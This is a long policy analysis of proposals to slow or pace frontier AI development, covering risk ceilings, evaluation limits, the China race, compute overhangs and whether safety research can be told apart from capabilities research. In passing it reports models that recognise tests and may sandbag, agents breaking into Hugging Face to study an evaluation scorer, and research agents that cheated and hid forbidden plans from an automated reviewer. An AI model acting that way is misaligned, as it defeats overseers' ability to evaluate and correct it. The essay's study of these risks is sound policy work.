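Developers can run capability tests only after they have built at least part of a model, but they can make a safety case earlier. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make such a case before frontier training. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki's November post also called for shared standards for challenging these arguments to find flaws before anyone first uses a model.

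The AI Futures Project would turn such arguments into a numerical risk estimate. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk that a company's work would create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average. Assessors would consider what the company was likely to build with all its methods together, so they wouldn't need to rule on the 10% method separately. They would also consider whether the company had a plan in case a training run produced a more capable model than expected.

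The group's example of a risk ceiling, 1% a month for each company, is based on pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three frontier companies, that is roughly 1% a month each. The group would set the ceiling somewhat higher, because the early months may be less risky than the later ones.

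Small steps can also add up to a large risk under a monthly ceiling. If three companies each use the full 1% for 18 months, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%, close to the group's target. But the rule is meant to give people more time, and if the same period lasted three years, the total would be 1 − 0.99^108 ≈ 66%, not far below the 75% of an unrestrained race. With five companies, it would reach 60% in 18 months. To limit the total risk, the government would have to set a total for the whole period and subtract each month's estimate from it, or lower the monthly ceiling as the slowdown lengthened.

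Unlike a compute limit, a risk ceiling could change how companies build models. According to the AI Futures Project, companies would have a reason to agree on methods that are safer but ten times less efficient, because these would help each one stay under the ceiling. A company that caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong aims would have a reason to withdraw that model, rather than only train the next one more slowly. Besides the danger of manipulation, the group warns that the monthly figure gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that takes years to produce results.

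### What the tests can no longer measure

All these proposals assume that somebody can measure what models can do, and that became harder in 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". If a law set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, METR's current tasks couldn't reliably show whether a model had crossed it.

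Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory during a task. ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. If a rule required a stop at 80%, the choice of harness would decide whether development stopped. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score matters more for safety because it shows what the model can do with good tools. Better harnesses can also appear after a model has passed its test.

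Models increasingly notice when they are being tested. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects this awareness to grow and current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly on tasks meant to reveal a danger. In August 2026, METR reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to have broken in mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A good test result therefore gives less assurance about a capable model than about a weak one.

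### Making a threshold dependable

A regulator can allow for some of this by halting development well before it becomes dangerous. If assessors think danger begins at level D, a company can gain up to s between tests, and the measurement may be wrong by e, development should stop no later than D − s − e. Suppose D is 180 points on an index, s is 1.5 because the agency tests every model, and e is 2. Development should then stop at 176.5. If the agency tests only after a 5-point gain, a model could gain almost 6.5 points before its review, and development would have to stop at about 171.5. Testing less often saves everyone money but requires development to stop at a lower score.

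The margin is only as reliable as the estimate of D. Pachocki's account of unexpected abilities suggests that nobody can yet estimate D precisely, which is a reason to set several thresholds with a review at each. An agency should also combine measures that fail in different ways. Perplexity would detect progress in pre-training, and tests of difficult tasks would detect gains from post-training. Outsiders would have to run those tests with the best harness available, on tasks the developer hasn't seen, and repeat them when better tools appeared. They could compare the results with the model's ordinary work inside the company to see whether its behaviour changes.

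The test for restarting development needs to be as definite as the test for stopping it. GovAI's fifth step depends on safety thresholds that its paper doesn't specify, and OpenAI expects that interpreting shared standards will always require some judgement. If a company had to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.70 until its monitoring was good enough, and nobody had defined "good enough" beforehand, the two sides would have to agree on a definition while the company's largest cluster stood idle.

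## The case against imposing a slowdown

Opponents of a slowdown expect that computing clusters would sit idle while officials argued over what "good enough" means. They object to the discretion those officials would have. They also argue that the United States would lose ground to China, that a rule could protect the largest companies, and that capabilities could jump when the slowdown ended. Some also think its supporters exaggerate the danger. A rule can meet one of these objections and still be open to another.

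### Officials with wide discretion

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an attack on the July letter, argues that there is "no magical dial" for slowing only the frightening parts of AI. A committee that slowed frontier research would also delay its results, which might include a cancer treatment. The writer expects the letter's signatories to staff the committee, because they have the expertise and people who disagreed with them wouldn't want to join.

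The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a more detailed case in a 2023 debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises. She predicted that safety research would need government approval because it might also advance capabilities, and that waiting for approval would slow it substantially. She also predicted that companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently. The 10% method would help them do that.

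Some supporters of pacing concede part of this. Leicht (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026) expects governments to try pacing before long, but writes that no one knows what it means or how to implement it. Westover (*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, 2026) argues on the AI Futures Project's blog that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would therefore rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under heavy pressure to let the work continue.

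The objection is very strong against any rule that requires a ruling on each project, such as Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty. It is much weaker against a limit on compute, because an auditor can count chips without judging the 10% method. Someone must still decide whether a customer is genuine, so some discretion remains. A compute limit also doesn't help the cancer patient if the treatment depends on a better model than any yet built. That is an objection to the harm caused by slowing down, and it would apply even if the line were perfectly clear.

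### The race with China

The Trump administration's main objection is that the United States would lose its lead. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 13 September the president conceded that guardrails were possible but accused "negative forces" of raising "things that won't happen". Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies held accountable for what they build but also stressed staying ahead. If the United States lost its commercial lead, it could lose its military lead too, because armed forces can use civilian models.

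Trump repeated his position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, where he called AI "almost completely good". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Only the first wording leaves room for a strong national law. The administration has instead tried to slow China, moving days before the speech to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries.

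Congress may take a different view. In September, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. By the end of November, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections had made such legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The race argument is strongest if China will not slow down too. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said after the American essays of 30 November that "development is paramount". Chinese experts quoted by Qi see both sides of the American debate as part of an effort to contain China. Treaties may not help much either. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more countries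 have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits American protection more than the treaty for the restraint of most allies. In the 2023 debate, David Manheim replied that proliferation would have been greater without international cooperation, and cited successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.

The main reply is that the United States can slow down for a while without losing. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* examines the reasons. Chinese companies train on the output of American models (distillation), adopt methods American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. They are now about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind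 without this help.

By these figures, if American companies stopped today and Chinese companies kept up their usual pace by copying what already existed, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months. If they had to rely entirely on their own research, they would need 13 or 14 months. A year is therefore plausible, but only if existing American models soon stopped being much help to them.

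The range is based on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, reported by ChinaTalk. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals, which should give them a 13-month lead. Distillation would then cut that lead by about half. The result is close to the seven-month gap that Epoch AI has measured, but a nine-month compute lead that distillation cut by only two months would fit that measurement equally well. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, so its value is still largely a guess.

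A stricter rule would take away more of the American lead. The sixteenfold advantage in research compute is four doublings, so on this estimate each halving of American research compute would eventually remove a quarter of the 13-month lead, or a little over three months. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or automated research would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it, which seems right for a rule that halves research compute. If the AI Futures Project's 5% share cut research compute tenfold, American companies would have only 1.6 times as much as Chinese ones, worth a lead of about two months. That lead would shrink more slowly because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy, but few governments would feel safe with so small a margin.

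The AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not preserve the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined foreign government, so China could steal a superhuman system soon after an American company built it. Slowing down to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. The weaknesses OpenAI found during its September pause make this more believable, but the argument works only if companies improve their security faster than Chinese intelligence services improve their attacks. The group adds that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it, but Leicht argues that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a "blunder".

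### Protection for the largest companies

David Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. In a 13 September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because their two companies were the frontier. He told them to stop pretending that they needed permission, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or an approval process that would override product liability. He also alleged that METR was not independent, because it was intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. If the companies refused to slow down without new rules, he would see their appeal as "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to turn regulation to their own advantage. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate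 intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him arguing that the companies already have a commercial reason to slow down, since customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring huge claims.

Events have partly supported Sacks, because OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026 without anyone's permission. But their pauses were short, and in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Sacks also assumes that the two companies face little competition at the frontier, which would let them slow it by themselves. Townhall calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, in which case a voluntary pause would hand customers to rivals. Sacks would have the companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, yet he rejects the antitrust waiver that would make such an agreement legally safe.

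Product liability is a serious alternative to an approval process. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December. A company that expects to pay for the damage from cyberattacks has a reason to prevent them. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, and it offers no remedy if people permanently lose control of an AI system.

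Supporters of pacing also worry about capture. Westover expects that weak safety cases would let companies continue dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". In the 2023 debate, Quintin Pope warned that AI already tends to concentrate power. He favoured rules to help small companies catch up and opposed rules reserving advanced AI for a few supposedly safer companies.

The AI Futures Project answers that a compute limit applies to every frontier company equally. This responds well to the fear that officials would favour their friends, but the limit could still protect the leaders, because equal percentages preserve the existing order. A newcomer with few chips can now compensate by using nearly all of them for research. If it had to use 70% for outside customers, it would lose that option, and it might not have enough customers to fill the quota. The government could exempt companies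 below a certain size, as Amodei's proposed law would, and tighten the limit as they grew.

### Chips and methods stored up during a pause

Belrose argues that a pause would create an overhang because chip makers would keep improving their products while AI companies waited. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes her figures. The computing power that a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, so at the same rate it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If a pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately and would miss the intermediate models, which are weaker and therefore safer to learn from.

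In a short pause, better methods could contribute more to the jump than better chips. Over two years, chips would offer about 1.7 times as much computing per dollar at Belrose's rate (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), while methods improving at 3x a year would become nine times as efficient. Together, these gains would allow a jump of about 16x. The true figure would probably be lower, since a pause would slow work on methods somewhat. Developers would also have made these gains without a pause, so the added danger comes from the gains taking effect all at once.

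PauseAI, a campaign group, calls an overhang a serious concern but says there are strong arguments against one occurring. In response, it would also pause relevant improvements to chips and algorithms, though it admits that the limit on algorithms would be harder to enforce. It would resume development only when people knew how to build safe systems, but would approve some training runs in the meantime so that researchers could learn from larger models. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts both kinds of research, and its exit conditions and single monitored project would keep anyone from starting a private race with the accumulated chips.

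These measures would reduce an overhang if the agreement lasted until its planned end. Governments could then release the gains gradually, for example by doubling the permitted training compute every three months, which would spread a 16x jump over a year. Belrose predicted that gradual release would fail politically, because pressure to lift the pause quickly would grow as countries outside it caught up. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of MIRI's papers) argued in the same debate that an indefinite pause would either collapse into an overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to survive. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause that might break down than against one with an orderly end. Both sides are guessing how long an agreement would hold.

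Even a rule that keeps every chip in use creates an overhang. A company that had cut research from 50% of its chips to 5% could increase its research compute tenfold as soon as the rule lapsed, by serving fewer customers. The AI Futures Project calls the compute that an international agreement keeps away from capabilities work "dry tinder". Its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which it considers less important for a domestic rule because a domestic rule would not last as long.

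### Doubts about the danger

Someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control has little reason to accept any of these drawbacks. In 2023 Belrose saw developers' success in making language models behave as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Her critics replied that a model could behave well towards people with power over it while having other aims. According to Astral Codex Ten, the debate did not settle the question.

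Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued after the November essays that AI is an engineering system built by people, not an uncontrollable force of nature. According to The Free Press Journal, he wants evidence and market forces, rather than powerful figures with vested interests, to set the pace. He compares AI with civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with innovation, and would make incident reporting mandatory. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed its limits.

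The break-in at Hugging Face counts against the confident version of this view, because OpenAI's controls failed on models that people were actively testing. It doesn't prove that control is impossible, and Gong could reasonably treat it as the kind of accident aviation regulators learn from, although that approach works only if the accidents are small enough to survive.

Some opponents of a long pause accept that AI is dangerous but think going without it would be more dangerous. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%. He thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, for example because of engineered diseases. These are personal guesses, and they count mainly against a halt of many decades. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help.

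### Building the tools without slowing down

The Institute for Progress avoids much of this dispute by recommending preparation now and no slowdown yet. In its August 2026 report, it examined three claims it identified in the employees' letter: that AI companies are getting closer to automating their research, that this would be dangerous, and that pacing is the right response. It found evidence for the first. The other two rest more on qualitative argument, though the institute does not rule them out. It wants near-term policies that focus on serious and irreversible harm and are worth having even if the danger proves small. It does not want them to hold back the spread of existing AI, penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

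Its 23 recommendations include these on automated AI R&D:

- Companies would voluntarily publish how much of their research AI systems do, how they divide their compute, and what is driving their progress.
- Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks and how they intend their models to behave, to report incidents, and to protect whistleblowers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would get at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside AI companies.
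- CAISI would write guidelines with risk thresholds, levels of human oversight, and plans for moving researchers and compute if a company crossed a threshold.
- CAISI and industry would build and test ways of verifying what AI chips are doing, including a fully verifiable data centre.
- The government would tighten chip export controls, help companies resist distillation, and use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines.

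The Institute for Progress would have the government encourage any company that crossed a threshold to move resources from the riskiest automated research to customers, new applications, safety research or protection against misuse. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. The institute also warns that an unprepared government could respond to a crisis with a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

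This is the easiest position to defend against the objections above, because most of the tools would be useful even without a slowdown. But it postpones the hardest work, since CAISI would still have to choose the thresholds. The institute warns that automated research could accelerate quickly and with little notice, so its approach works only if the government can recognise when to act and respond in time.

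### Evidence that would change the argument

Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi similarly attributes much of the current dispute to disagreement about how fast AI will improve. He quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July letter but wants only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. Opponents of a slowdown who expect ordinary progress should reconsider if automated research pushed Epoch AI's index well above its recent 14 points a year. Supporters would have much less reason for urgency if companies automated most of their research and the index kept rising at the old rate.

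A test of the China estimate may already be under way. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic has said publicly that early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If that holds and copying matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, the gap should widen from about seven months towards 13. If the gap stays the same even though the defences work, Chinese companies depend less on American models than the AI Futures Project assumes, and an American halt could last much less than a year. The test would be inconclusive if Chinese companies got around the defences, for example by using resellers or training on the coding steps users can still see.

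A trial of compute shares at two or three companies would show how often auditors had to make disputed judgements and whether smaller companies fell further behind. Frequent disputes would support the objection to official discretion, and a widening gap would support Sacks's argument. Anthropic's next flagship model, whose postponed training begins in January, will offer a modest test of the overhang argument once it is finished. If it improves on its predecessor by much more than usual, that would suggest the delay stored up progress instead of preventing it, although one model could also be unusually good for other reasons.

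## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

Most proposals for slowing AI allow for safety research. The AI Futures Project would reserve up to a quarter of a company's compute for it, and Amodei would exempt it from the 60-to-90-day wait. If nobody can tell safety research from capabilities research, an exemption allows the work that the rule is supposed to stop. A rule with no exemption, such as Article VIII of MIRI's treaty, stops work that could make AI safer.

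Safety research can advance capabilities in three ways. The same work may improve both safety and capabilities, as when engineers correct training data that taught a model to bluff and the model also becomes better at mathematics. A safety method may make a model reliable enough to sell, which brings in money for the next model. And research into how models work may suggest better designs. A regulator could test for a direct improvement as soon as a project ends, but the other two effects may take years to appear, often at another company.

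Even a pure safety result can remove an obstacle to capabilities progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may hold back capability development, because people can't make good use of uncontrollable systems in automated research or products.

### Human feedback, from safety project to ChatGPT

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to score well with the second. Today's version goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI as safety research. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he wanted a working basic method so that researchers could study where it fails, for example when people can't judge whether an answer is good. His manager,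 Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human judgements from the start instead of simulated ones.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Since the computing needed to run a model rises roughly with its size, users got answers they liked better for less than 1% of the computing. Yet the trained models did slightly worse than GPT-3 on standard language tests. A regulator who looked only at those tests would have concluded that RLHF did not advance capabilities.

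OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. One attributes most of the success to RLHF and guesses that ChatGPT brought roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Another replies that a free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. The second commenter guesses that without the release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Christiano's own "wild" guess is that his work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

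These are guesses, and they depend on whether companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots behave well. But the history is a serious problem for any rule that classifies research by its purpose. RLHF was safety research by any reasonable reading of its developers' aims, and a regulator in 2017 would have been right to classify it that way.

### Studying models and testing them for danger

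Interpretability research examines the computation inside a model. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A year later the designers of Mamba, a rival to the transformer, used a task based on induction heads to check that their design could do the same. The test was quick and needed very little compute. The finding may have given them little else, because they also used another copying task that didn't come from interpretability.

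Tests for dangerous capabilities can help developers more directly. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, testers need a set of tasks, some tools and a program that scores the results. Reinforcement learning uses the same things, so a company can turn the test into training material. Testers may also have to train the model on the tasks to bring out its full ability. The AI Futures Project recommends this for AI R&D, and it produces a model that is better at AI R&D. Auditors could require the company to delete that version.

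### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to tell safety research apart from capabilities research by measurement. They titled their paper *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

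| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 89% |
| Knowledge of moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 78% |
| People's votes between chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20% |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
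| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions (three attacks) | −43% to −28% |
| Ethical conduct in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −50% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −88% to −81% |

Around half of the benchmarks examined closely tracked capability. GPQA was designed for experiments in scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge well, but developers can raise a model's GPQA score just by making the model larger. An exemption for any work that improves scores on a safety benchmark would therefore exempt ordinary capabilities research. More capable models tend to do worse on the benchmarks at the bottom of the table, so progress on those probably needs something other than more capability.

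However, these correlations describe benchmarks rather than the individual projects a regulator would have to classify. A method can make one model more truthful without changing anything else, even if truthfulness and capability rise together across models. Similarly, Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates, has a 96% correlation with accuracy across language models but can still isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. Their analysis also leaves out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

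Researchers disagree about whether some benchmarks measure safety or capabilities. Ren and colleagues treat Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark, while *PropensityBench* (2025) uses Chatbot Arena ratings as its measure of general capability. Both choices are understandable given the history of RLHF. *PropensityBench* found a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and its own safety score, a measure of how rarely models choose dangerous actions.

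Results for newer models are less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models must spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. Scores that counted both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general-knowledge test. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the score counted only how often models recognised safe records, although it had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. Wang and colleagues call their analyses exploratory, and the difference between the 21-model and 40-model figures could be due to chance. Still, a regulator who exempted work on "low-correlation" benchmarks could get a different list of exempt benchmarks with each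 choice of models and scoring formula.

The benchmarks that are separate from capability don't all measure a single quality called safety either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared the ones that Ren and colleagues had found to be separate, and many had very low correlations with each other. The three jailbreak tests were the clear exception.

### Safety research that relies on frontier models

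*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do safety research. The team, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used Claude Opus 4.8 for the agents. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the scores. Five agents shared their results for up to 48 hours. The team tried this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. In all ten cases, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

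Experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. That version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

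If these results hold up, keeping the newest models from safety researchers would hinder their work, which is the main objection to a nine-month age limit without exemptions. Even a short exemption could help. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, a safety team could run a 60-hour search five times before capabilities researchers were allowed to use the model.

The same system could do capabilities research if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with coding tests. But the agents' goal is written down, so auditors could read which scores the agents are trying to raise. That gives them an advantage over anyone who must judge a human researcher's intentions.

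Research with that goal could still make a model more capable. Chen and colleagues reject a method if it clearly makes the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they accept one that makes it better. This makes sense for a company, but a regulator trying to slow capabilities would also need to check for gains. Auditors also couldn't rely on the agents' own descriptions. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer.

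Automation may still help capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that safety is harder to measure, partly because AI systems may hide misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their claims to failures that existing tests can detect. This possible imbalance is an argument for giving safety researchers better access to frontier models than capabilities researchers get, but not for advancing the frontier faster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reasons that doubling the speed of development halves the time researchers have to use each generation of models for safety work before the next replaces it.

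### Judging by purpose or by effect

The simplest remedy is to accept a project's stated purpose, as Anthropic does during its waiting period. This takes almost no work, but it would have exempted RLHF, and it rewards companies for relabelling their work. Ren and colleagues complain that people already tend to count research as safety research because a safety team published it. Under a strict research ban, by contrast, many safety researchers would probably face close monitoring, because Scher would treat people whose legitimate work resembles restricted research as high-risk.

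A regulator could instead judge research by its measured effect on capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a regulator that arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges them for the extra risk, and spends the money on safety research. In the model, ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the correlation between the funded work and capability. The work contributes to safety in proportion to 1 − ρ and to capabilities in proportion to ρ. At ρ = 0.2, each dollar does 80% as much for safety as it would with no overlap, and at ρ = 0.8 only 20%. A larger fund doesn't help if ρ is too high.

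No data support the model. The correlation it takes from Ren and colleagues describes how a benchmark ranks finished models, so it can't measure how much of a project's value goes to capabilities. Many of their correlations are also negative, and a share of spending can't be negative.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the safety method and compare the results, but small gains would be hard to detect. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so an improvement like the 10% method would probably go undetected. A regulator that tested projects one at a time could miss dozens of such gains. Perplexity would be a finer measure, but it would not have shown the gain in usefulness that people saw in InstructGPT.

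### Publication and estimates of spillover

The AI Futures Project hopes to avoid these judgements with its publication rule for safety compute, which would start at 5% of a company's compute. Auditors would then only have to check that the work is public. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more than the standard exceptions allow. The auditors would see the complete records and have to make sure any capabilities progress was published.

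If a company has to share the results with rivals, it has less reason to use this compute for capabilities research, but it still has some, because it must use the compute for published work anyway. Suppose it can choose between a safety result and a method that halves the cost of serving customers. If it publishes the method, it gives up any lead over rivals but still saves the money. Methods that work best at large scale would also help the company with the most chips more than its smaller competitors.

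Publication also makes some safety research less useful. The most relevant experiments use a company's best model and its production code, so publishing them would show rivals how the company trains its models. To avoid this, a company might study older or simplified systems, and the results might not apply to the model it sells. Chen and colleagues did their ten main studies on open models and released the code, which reveals little. Their trial on Opus 4.8 is closer to what a developer needs to know, but a full account of it could reveal much more about Anthropic's training. Chinese companies could also read whatever is published. The AI Futures Project would therefore have an American rule require publication only of safety research, and an international agreement require publication of all AI research.

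As an alternative, the group suggests that auditors confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would adjust the safety share accordingly, and the company could keep its methods private. The group's forecast of an effective 10% for capabilities implies a 20% spillover rate, since it counts the 25% for safety as another 5% for capabilities. If the true rate were 40%, the effective share would be 15%, and the government would have to halve the safety share to 12.5% to bring it back to 10%.

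These estimates would be subject to the same pressure as any other expert judgement, and nobody yet knows the true rate. Publication is safer while the safety share is small. Once auditors have a record of reasonably accurate estimates, the government could let companies keep more of their methods private.

### Work to exempt, and how to settle the rest

Some safety work could have an exemption with little risk:

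- protecting models from theft, and monitoring or containing them while they run, since none of this changes the model or the way developers train it
- removing knowledge useful for weapons and making models harder to jailbreak, provided that someone also checks for unexpected capability gains
- testing finished models, if outside testers keep the tasks private and give the company only the results

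Even safety research that doesn't directly improve capabilities can speed up AI by making companies and customers more willing to use it. A regulator who refused exemptions for this reason would have to refuse them for almost all successful safety research.

Disputed safety research includes training that makes models more truthful or helpful, scalable oversight, interpretability research on frontier models, and automated safety research that develops new training methods. A government could measure the spillover from this work by giving an independent group a set of finished projects without labels, for example fifty from safety teams and fifty from capabilities teams. The group would train models of several sizes with and without each method. For every gain in capability or in usefulness to people, it would calculate how much extra compute would have produced the same gain. The spillover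 rate is the average gain per unit of research compute in the safety projects divided by the same average in the capabilities projects.

If the rate for a type of research were well below 20%, companies could have a large safety share for it without publishing their methods. If the rate were far above 20%, the government should keep the share near 5% or count the work as capabilities research. Interpretability and training for truthfulness might have very different rates, and each would then need its own rule. The experiment would miss ideas that take years to reach a product, as RLHF did. To trace those, companies would have to record which earlier findings their engineers used in each new model.

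## How safety and commercial work is put to military use

Armed forces can benefit from most commercial AI and from some of the safety research that is easiest to exempt from a pacing rule, such as work on making models harder to manipulate. A general-purpose model that summarises contracts for a law firm can, unchanged, summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service. A rule that treats civilian and military work differently has to sort projects by who will use the result, which engineers often don't know during development.

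### Routes from civilian to military use

The most direct way to put a commercial model to military use is through a new contract. The company runs its existing model on computers approved for classified material, and the contract specifies what the customer may do with it. This requires no research or training, so a rule that limits either would not affect it.

Armed forces can also train an existing model further on their own data. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, for work such as processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but it couldn't recall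 a model that anyone could download.

Such training needs very little compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the records averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them took 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP, or a little over an hour on one H100. That is about 1/2,500 of the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, questioned whether so little data could have added much ability. If she was right, nearly all of the tool's ability came from Meta's civilian training.

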